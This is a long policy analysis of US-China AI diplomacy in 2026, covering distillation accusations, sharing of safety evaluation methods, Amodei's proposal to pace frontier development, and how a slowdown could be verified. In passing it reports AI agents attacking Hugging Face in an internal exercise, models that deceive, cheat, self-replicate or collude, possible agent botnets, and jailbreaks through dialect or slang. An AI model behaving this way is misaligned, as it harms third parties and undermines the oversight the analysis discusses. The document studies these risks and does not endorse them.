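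China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July, the Chinese government had accused American developers of training on material from Chinese models.

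The ministry had answered the July accusation in much the same way. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to a note accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both statements could be true, but the second makes the first harder to believe.

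If a gang used a copy of Kimi K3 to shut down a hospital, the gang would be guilty, but the United States could also blame Moonshot for publishing the model. If Kratsios is right that K3's abilities came from copying Anthropic's model, China could in turn blame Anthropic for failing to stop the copying.

Each government's explanation of China's AI progress implies more responsibility for its own side than it would like. Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, any dangerous abilities in Chinese models originally came from American companies, which could reduce the danger by guarding their own models better. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China's progress came from "high-level self-reliance", which would mean that Chinese developers created these abilities themselves and are fully answerable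 for publishing them.

It would be more sensible to assign responsibility for copying and publishing separately. Publishing a model can't be reversed, so the company that does it should answer for how dangerous the model is at that moment, wherever its abilities came from. The company whose model others copied should answer for how well it checked its customers. Each government could then make demands of its own developers without first settling who copied whom.

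American safeguards may already limit what Chinese developers can copy by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. A developer cannot collect many examples of how to attack a network from a model that refuses to give them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse than American models on cyber tasks. This is only a guess, and a shortage of chips could explain the same result. If the guess is correct, stronger refusals in American models would also make the Chinese models trained on them less dangerous.

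The distillation dispute also makes it harder to share information about criminals. Companies look for similar signs to detect criminals and competitors copying their models, such as false identities, stolen cards and unusual patterns of questions. If American companies sent detailed records of misuse to Beijing, as Chan's proposal might require, the companies they accuse of copying could learn how to avoid detection. Police could still exchange suspects' names, their targets and the kind of attack they planned, without the companies revealing which signs gave the suspects away.

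## Sharing safety research and testing methods

The Straits Times reported that Bessent said in New York on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Better testing in either country would protect people in both. But some of the knowledge used to make a model safer or assess its dangers also helps developers make it more capable.

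### How safety work can make a model more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that has other uses. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Developers use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models more useful in general and can teach them any set of values. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the method works as well for Chinese Communist Party ideology as for freedom and equality.

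Tests for dangerous capabilities can also be used to train models in those capabilities. Suppose American testers build a hundred simulated computer networks and a program that scores how far a model gets into each one. A developer who obtained both could train a model to hack better by letting it attack the networks thousands of times and reinforcing whatever raised its score.

Testers also need elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. Without these techniques, they would underestimate what a determined criminal could do with the model. But a good elicitation technique can also improve a model directly. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

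RAND gives a less obvious example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a few cases, interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but need less hardware. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips because of American export controls.

RAND also worries about sharing what it calls "seatbelts and brakes". A Chinese general who distrusts an AI system will keep it out of weapons. If American research made the system somewhat more reliable, the general might start to use it, and its remaining faults could then cause a crisis. This objection applies even to research that reveals nothing about how to build a better model. Taken to its conclusion, though, the objection would favour keeping Chinese AI unreliable, which would be bad for its users, including many Americans.

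Chinese researchers are skilled and would probably discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. If China lags by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as Britain's AISI estimated, an exchange that saved Chinese developers one month would remove between a seventh and a quarter of that lag, a real loss for the United States. However, only unpublished methods could save so much time. American researchers published RLHF years ago and Chinese developers use it routinely, so discussing it with them now would give away very little.

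### Four areas of research and four risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to work out which kinds of research carry the least danger of this sort. Siddiqui had also worked on the comparison of policy documents. This time the researchers asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together, and they considered four areas:

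- Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
- Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including companies' safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident.
- Infrastructure means shared tools and equipment for safety research, from testing software to a computing centre.
- Evaluations are methods for measuring how capable or how safe a model is.

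They then assessed four risks in each area. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, which would worry a country that wanted the benefits for itself. It might help the rival in particular catch up. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or it might let a partner do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two sides wrote together.

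| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Particular help to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

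No rating is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that cooperating on verification mechanisms and protocols would be less challenging than cooperating on the other two areas, but they did not advise governments to avoid the other two.

Testing protocols are well suited to cooperation because writing one mostly means recording what everyone involved already knows. If Chinese and American engineers all know to test a model with jailbreaks, neither side learns anything new when a joint protocol includes that test. Neither side needs access to the other's models to write the protocol. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own products.

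Verification is a good area for cooperation because the parties can agree beforehand on exactly what they will check. A developer makes a claim, and the mechanism confirms or refutes it without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The two governments also have good reason to develop the mechanisms jointly, because neither would trust a checking device that the other had designed alone. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

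Building a verification mechanism poses more risk than the finished mechanism does. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see its security systems, and a partner could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later. Researchers suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

These ratings are informed judgements, and all 22 authors work at Western institutions. A Chinese security official might well consider a foreign inspector in a data centre more than a moderate risk. The ratings also cover only risks, leaving benefits for later research. This matters because part of what makes a protocol safe may also mean that it adds little. Verification could be very valuable, especially for a joint slowdown, but many of the methods it needs do not exist yet. Mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended do not work for language models, and methods of checking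 computing power are at an early stage.

In Bessent's plan, the exchange of "best practices" sounds like work on protocols, an easier area for cooperation, while "evaluating and testing" belongs to evaluations, a harder one. Much of the difficulty would depend on how closely the two sides worked together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. American and Chinese officials could coordinate by comparing methods and then each testing their own country's models. The American and British testing institutes collaborated in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release. OpenAI seems unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access.

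### A biology test and a form for its results

A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus would be risky to share. American biologists might write 100 questions about the steps at which amateurs usually fail, together with the correct answers. Giving the test to Chinese testers would reveal which steps American experts consider hardest, and the answers would help anyone trying to make the virus. A careless or dishonest recipient could also train a model on the questions, which would raise its score and make the test useless for measuring how dangerous that model is.

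The alternative is to keep the questions secret and agree on how to report the results. A common form could cover details that wouldn't help anyone make a virus: the exact model version, the number of questions and attempts, the tools the model could use, whether the company's filters were on, and how human experts did on the same questions.

The form would still be useful. Suppose the model refuses to answer 60 of the 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right. One tester might report a score of 36 percent and another 90 percent, and both would be correct. The first figure describes what an ordinary user would get. The second comes closer to what a criminal could get from an open-weight model after removing its refusals, although the 60 refused questions may have been harder. Officials who saw only the two percentages could easily think they were looking at different models.

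This example supports the low rating for protocols and the higher one for evaluations, but the categories are broad. A test of whether a model makes false statements is also an evaluation, and it contains nothing secret. A completed form can reveal that a company has built a model with a dangerous ability, so the two governments would probably exchange the harmless blank form long before any results from unreleased models.

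QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs article, proposes that the two countries share how to run tests while keeping the tests' content secret. For instance, testers can study biological risk by putting people of varying skill in a secure laboratory and comparing those who have help from AI with those who have only published literature. The two countries could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments could stand in for dangerous ones. They would withhold the precise biological knowledge and the prompts that got the most out of the model.

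They could treat red teams, groups that try to break a model's safeguards, in the same way. Testers could discuss how to organise a team or when to use another AI model instead of human experts, without disclosing the attacks that worked. This distinction is sensible, but a tester who knows which kinds of attack the other side tries can guess some of the details.

A sealed computer system may eventually allow more cooperation on testing. The owner of a model and the owner of a test could both load their material onto the system, which would release only the score, so the model's owner would not see the questions and the test's owner would not see the model's parameters. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of the idea. Both governments would have to trust the hardware, so this approach also depends on progress in verification.

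### The locks on nuclear weapons

People who favour cooperation often point out that the United States once helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer. The technology was the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that prevents a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, some on allied aircraft. Officials feared that someone might use one without the president's permission, so President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in 1962.

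A Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a war just as easily, so American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American devices in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They rely on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, *Keep your enemies safer*, and give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

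RAND adds a third reason, that American and Soviet experts had already been in contact. It argues that the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. In Pakistan's case, American officials also had the original "seatbelts and brakes" worry, that better locks would encourage the government to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could make nuclear war more likely overall.

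By the 1990s, when American and Chinese weapons laboratories were in regular contact, newer locks were deep inside the warhead and harder to explain without revealing something about the weapon. The contacts ended after only a few years, after American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs. The Soviet Union had benefited from existing contacts while the technology was still simple, an advantage China did not have. It is hard to tell from so few cases whether the contacts or the simple technology mattered more.

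Cooperation with China went better outside weapons design. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the two countries began to work together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. He recalls that China was a latecomer in all these fields and "eager to learn", while the United States was "pre-eminent in all". This large gap in knowledge did not prevent cooperation, and may have given both sides clear roles.

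Scientists kept some of these relationships going for decades. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University worked with Chinese experts on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) credits the long ties between the two countries' scientists for this work. In 2016, the two governments also opened a joint training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk, strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. Contacts between experts can evidently outlast official cooperation, but they are not enough to sustain it.

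### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. An American official in 1962 could share the principle knowing that, at worst, the Soviets would gain firmer control of their arsenal. The same AI research can improve both safety and performance, so officials have to judge each technique separately.

The United States also has no AI equivalent of the weapon lock to share. Engineers could test whether a locked weapon stayed locked, but no developer in either country has a method that reliably prevents a model from doing harm. The two countries would therefore mostly be sharing attempts at a solution.

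The general ideas in AI safety are largely public. Anyone can read how to train a model to refuse requests or how to organise a red team, whereas the principle of the nuclear lock was still new information in 1962. Most of what the leading companies still withhold is detail, which is where the commercial and military secrets are. That leaves fairly little knowledge that is both unpublished and safe to share, such as practical experience with how tests go wrong.

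Securing a model's parameters against theft is perhaps the closest equivalent to the lock. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for this that would not reveal any company's own defences. Better security would stop criminals from stealing a closed model without making the model more capable. It would also stop foreign spies, so each government might hesitate to improve the other's defences if its own intelligence agency hoped to get past them.

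### What each country could bring

The United States would bring more experience of testing unreleased models. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, has worked with British testers and a network of similar institutes in other countries. In a 2024 network trial, several institutes tested models together using Inspect, a free software tool from the British institute, and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore that is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American AI companies and independent evaluators have their own methods, which the government cannot share without their agreement.

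According to the article on QOSHE, China has less capacity to measure catastrophic risks, and its regulators long concentrated on political content. The best evidence that this has begun to change is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025. It evaluated 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French) for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines), and collusion between AI agents.

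The researchers set two thresholds for most of these risks. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, while one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further until the danger has been reduced. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication and deception. Newer models also tended to have lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

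The Chinese testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and asked for more detailed study. The article on QOSHE puts this more strongly, claiming that the laboratory "identified" such risks in most models. An official who read only the article could conclude that the testers had found a danger, when they had reported uncertainty. A common reporting format would also help prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

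The 2025 results are too old to show how dangerous today's models are. They also show the limits of Chinese testers' access. The American closed models tested were available to any customer, and they did not include larger models on sale at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the evaluation shows that Chinese researchers already ask many of the same questions as American ones. They ran some of their tests with Inspect, a British government tool they could use without any agreement between governments because the British institute had published it.

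The February update to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools. It also proposes ways to reduce the risks, which might interest American developers more than another set of scores. It covers five areas, which do not include biological and chemical risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), released the same month, presents another framework for evaluating frontier risks, developed mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

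RAND thinks the United States could learn most from China about rules and procedures. RAND counted three Chinese AI regulations in January 2025, and all of them required some form of incident reporting. Chinese officials could explain which reports were useful and which companies avoided reporting. Their explanations would also help with the incident channel, and would reveal nothing about how to build a model.

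To share safety research and testing methods, the economic officials who now lead the talks would have to bring testers with them. According to the article on QOSHE, the 2024 Geneva talks failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with chip controls. China's testers could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory.

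### Who would give and who would receive

The United States would probably share more technical methods than it received. RAND considers the United States clearly ahead in technical safety, and American testers have access to more capable models, which are more informative to study. Bessent seemed to expect a one-way transfer. He told CNBC in May that the government would put "US best practices, US values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead.

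Chinese officials are unlikely to accept being taught by the United States as readily as their predecessors did in the 1970s. China was far behind in nuclear science then, but its AI developers are months behind and have many users abroad. "US values" would be especially hard to accept because Chinese regulators require models to uphold different values. The two governments would do better to limit the exchange to dangers they both recognise, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons.

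Some Americans will object from the other direction. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that in September Bessent called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal." He can hardly ask American companies to show their best elicitation techniques to the developers he accuses of stealing. He could still ask the companies to help with a common form for results or with laboratory safety, neither of which would help anyone copy a model.

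The United States can benefit from sharing safety methods even if China shares less in return. When it explained its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union, it benefited from a lower risk of an unauthorised launch and did not need a Soviet lock in exchange. Similarly, if American advice led a Chinese developer to find and fix a weakness before publishing a model's weights, Americans would be safer from criminals who used that model.

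China could also help test American models in Chinese dialects and slang, which American testers find hard to do themselves. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing models in many languages requires people who know the languages and cultures. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a Chinese dialect or when the user hides it in local slang. Chinese testers are well placed to find such gaps, and their work would help as long as they reported the gaps to the developer before publishing them.

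Trump told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A voluntary exchange of methods should be compatible with that position, but a binding common standard probably would not be. The two governments could start by separately testing the same open-weight model on a subject that is not secret and comparing their results. Neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model, and they could use any large difference in the scores to decide which parts of their methods to discuss first.

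## The proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models

Better testing makes AI safer only if developers have time to fix the problems that tests find. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for that time in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly and China to join the effort eventually, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China throughout.

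### What Amodei proposed

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done the work. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the July attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no more disobedient, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

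People have called for a pause since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time well.

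His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
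- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

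Amodei's September essay says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed further, he fears, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided, and perhaps give China military dominance. He therefore asked the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Sputnik, 2026, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*).

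Asking for both a slowdown and a wider US lead makes some sense. If a country can slow down only by the size of its lead, a larger lead gives it more time to work on safety. But the last step of the plan needs China's consent, and the plan would leave China further behind.

### How the two governments answered

Trump rejected the idea within two days. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins", according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times. The next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). Just after Xi's visit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

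Trump and Amodei agree that the United States must not lose its lead. Amodei would give up some of that lead for safety, while Trump doesn't accept that the danger is serious enough to justify doing so. However, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on 29 September, and Amodei thinks it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. The American government has therefore resisted a slowdown more firmly than it has resisted the outside scrutiny that would make it possible to verify one.

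Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. In the published remarks he objected to Amodei's portrayal of China and called for all parties to work together, but he didn't say whether China would consider slowing down. The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

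Other Chinese critics said more about the proposal itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called it contradictory because Amodei wants both to gain China's cooperation and to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. These are reasons to look closely at Amodei's evidence, but the case for concern doesn't depend on his word, because the Hugging Face attack happened at a rival company and outside investigators examined it.

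### Why Chinese officials see less reason to slow down

Kyle Chan thinks many American safety experts wrongly assume that their Chinese counterparts have the same worries. Leading American companies are intent on recursive self-improvement and think it may take off soon. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe the takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading the use of AI throughout the economy.

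The Chinese government's AI rules reflect other fears. Officials don't want chatbots to say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, harm children, or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. A company can satisfy these rules without slowing its research. Chan asks why China would agree to a slowdown when it does not think a crisis is imminent and its companies are trying to move faster to catch up.

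Fear of American AI also gives China a reason to hurry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find security holes at scale and carry out complex hacking, and he mentioned the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who expects attacks that use American models will probably want better Chinese models for defence. A slowdown that began while the American models were ahead would leave China exposed for longer.

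Some Chinese scholars go further and see the whole discussion as an attempt to freeze the current ranking in AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". The newspaper's editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The state controls Global Times, so the experts it quotes are better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion. Still, the critics' claim about motive has some basis, because Amodei says openly that he wants to preserve the American lead.

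Chinese documents suggest that officials have their own concerns about AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed possible future risks, including AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to take control from people. The version published a year later added a principle on preventing loss of control. Both versions are guidance, so companies can legally ignore them. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests also cover uncontrolled AI research, which is close to the self-improvement that worries Amodei.

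Chan himself reports that concern is rising. Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. These statements show that Chinese officials know about the danger, but they give little indication of when officials expect it. The Shanghai laboratory's reassuring 2025 results on uncontrolled AI research would encourage the view that the danger is distant. Chan's account is therefore most convincing on timing, though it could soon be out of date if a Chinese company had an accident like OpenAI's.

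The documents do less to address the suspicion about the ranking, because someone can take loss of control seriously and still think a particular plan mainly protects Anthropic. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described China's question to reporters: if the United States wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

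### What would happen if the United States slowed down alone

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In May, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, which at that rate equals about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12). Because this estimate does not measure China's lag behind the United States, the calculation illustrates the problem but does not forecast when China would catch up.

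If American developers halve their pace to 7 points a year and Chinese developers continue at 14, the 4.7-point gap shrinks by 7 points a year and closes in about 8 months. The Chinese pace could also fall, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. If it falls by a quarter, to 10.5 points a year, the gap shrinks by 3.5 points a year and closes in about 16 months.

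In the eight-month case, the American developers make as much progress as they would normally have made in four months. When the Chinese developers catch up, the best model in the world is therefore four months behind where it would have been. If the Americans stopped completely, the delay would still be four months, because the Chinese would catch up in that time. As long as the Chinese developers' pace doesn't change, the delay can't exceed their original lag, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's limit.

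The numbers change with the estimate of the lag. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that China's frontier AI was generally considered about seven months behind, a figure that does compare the two countries. The table uses both lags and assumes that American developers work at half speed. "Delay" means how much later the world's best model reaches a given level than it would have without the slowdown, measured when the gap closes.

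| Chinese pace | 4-month lag: gap closes after | Delay | 7-month lag: gap closes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 4 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Down by a quarter | 16 months | 8 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| Down by a third | 24 months | 12 months | 42 months | 21 months |
| Down by half | Never | Keeps growing | Never | Keeps growing |

For the United States to gain even the shorter of the two periods Amodei hopes for without being overtaken, Chinese development would have to slow by a third if China is four months behind, or by about a fifth if it is seven months behind. Whether that could happen without an agreement depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress.

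The blog post *America First* suggests that Chinese developers may rely heavily on copying American models. If Chinese models improve largely by copying published American ones, slowing the American models would slow the Chinese ones too, without a treaty. The post points out that the same people sometimes claim both that China copies and that it would race ahead if the United States slowed down. Bessent's statement that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models also implies that an American slowdown would slow China, though he did not draw that conclusion. Amodei concedes in his November essay that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field".

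*America First* describes its argument as speculation and calls for research to measure what share of a foreign model's abilities comes from American models. The evidence so far is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The measured lag is shorter, so Chinese developers are somehow making up for their shortage of chips. They could be copying American models, which would stop helping as they caught up, or using their chips more efficiently, which would continue to help.

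In his April testimony to the same House committee, Chan described a lot of work on efficiency. Chinese companies have relied heavily on designs that save computing power by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the Chinese pace would fall by some amount that nobody can yet estimate. A president would have to decide whether to slow down alone without knowing that amount.

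American companies could also slow only their releases and keep improving their models in private. Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the American companies could preserve their lead. This might help against criminals, who would wait longer for powerful open-weight models. But it would do little about loss of control, which can happen during internal use, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an internal exercise. Keeping the best models secret would also make that danger harder for others to see.

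All of these figures assume steady progress. Recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks nobody should rush, might speed up whoever reaches it first. In that case, a follower that reached it during an American slowdown could close the gap in less than 8 months and then build a lead of its own.

### How anyone could check

Even an American president who wanted a joint slowdown would face the objection that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, since neither country can see what models the other has trained but not announced. Chinese leaders would have the same trouble verifying an American promise, and perhaps more, because the best American models are mostly closed.

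Chips are the most obvious thing to count. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with what each data centre declares. They could then work out the most computation a developer could have done. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform a million billion calculations a second can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days. An agreement could limit the size of a single training run, and inspectors could use this kind of estimate to show that a given site could not have exceeded the limit.

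The inventory would need to be very accurate, especially in the United States. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. If inspectors missed 5 percent of the American capacity, the missing amount would equal a quarter of China's total capacity.

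A Chinese inventory would have a different weakness. Some Chinese companies may hold smuggled chips, and the American government would learn from an honest declaration which of its export controls had failed and who had broken them. Others rent computing power in foreign data centres, where inspectors visiting China would not find it. The governments could promise not to punish anyone for what the inventory revealed, but American politicians might well see that as an amnesty for smugglers.

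Counting chips also doesn't show whether a company is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors in a data centre could look at how the chips are connected, since training a large model usually needs very fast links between thousands of them. Researchers have also proposed that developers keep detailed records of each training run, so that inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces and check whether the results match. Bucknall and colleagues noted that methods of checking computing power are still at an early stage. These methods would have to work even when a government was trying to cheat, which is much harder than working in a trial where everyone cooperates.

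Large data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity and produce so much heat. Satellites can find them, and utility records can help. A developer could try to spread a training run over many smaller sites, though this would slow the run. The more serious difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given result halved each year, a model that needs twice the limit today could be trained within the limit next year. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and would probably argue about it every time.

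Unlike people who only inspect buildings, evaluators inside the companies could read the plans for the next model, talk to the engineers, and find out how much of the research AI agents were doing. Amodei says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", and he calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Their access is especially important for his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because counting chips doesn't show whether people or AI agents designed the experiments.

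Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators. He seems to recognise this, since his November outline would make embedded evaluators one of the principles of a new law.

Embedded evaluators would be much harder to use between the two countries. The American government would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials read OpenAI's research plans, and China would not want an American team at DeepSeek. Each country could appoint evaluators for its own companies and send the other a summary, but each government would have to trust people its rival had chosen. A team from a third country might be acceptable to both. None of these arrangements would reveal a secret military project, because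 evaluators can only enter the places they know about.

Imperfect checks could still be useful if they caught cheating quickly. Suppose both countries have agreed to work at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, gaining 7 points a year on the other. If inspectors catch it after three months, it has gained 1.75 points, or about six weeks of normal progress. That would cut an American lead of 4.7 points to about 3 if China cheated, or widen it to about 6.5 if the United States did. The United States can therefore tolerate slower detection than China can, although American politicians worry more openly about being cheated.

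### Who would have to move first

In Amodei's plan, American companies act first. Anthropic has already opened itself to evaluators without asking anything of China. In the next step, American and allied companies would limit their pace while they still had a lead. But competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need the government's permission. Trump opposes the slowdown, and without his support that step is unlikely, even if many chief executives favor it.

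In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's example will do enough, objecting that the company is itself racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race as well. If he is right, an American company that adopts better safety practices while continuing to advance may speed up its rivals more than it reassures them. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues for a "commanding lead" on the grounds that a close race would be destabilising. But Bauschard warns that Chinese leaders who saw such a lead coming might act before it became permanent, for instance against Taiwan.

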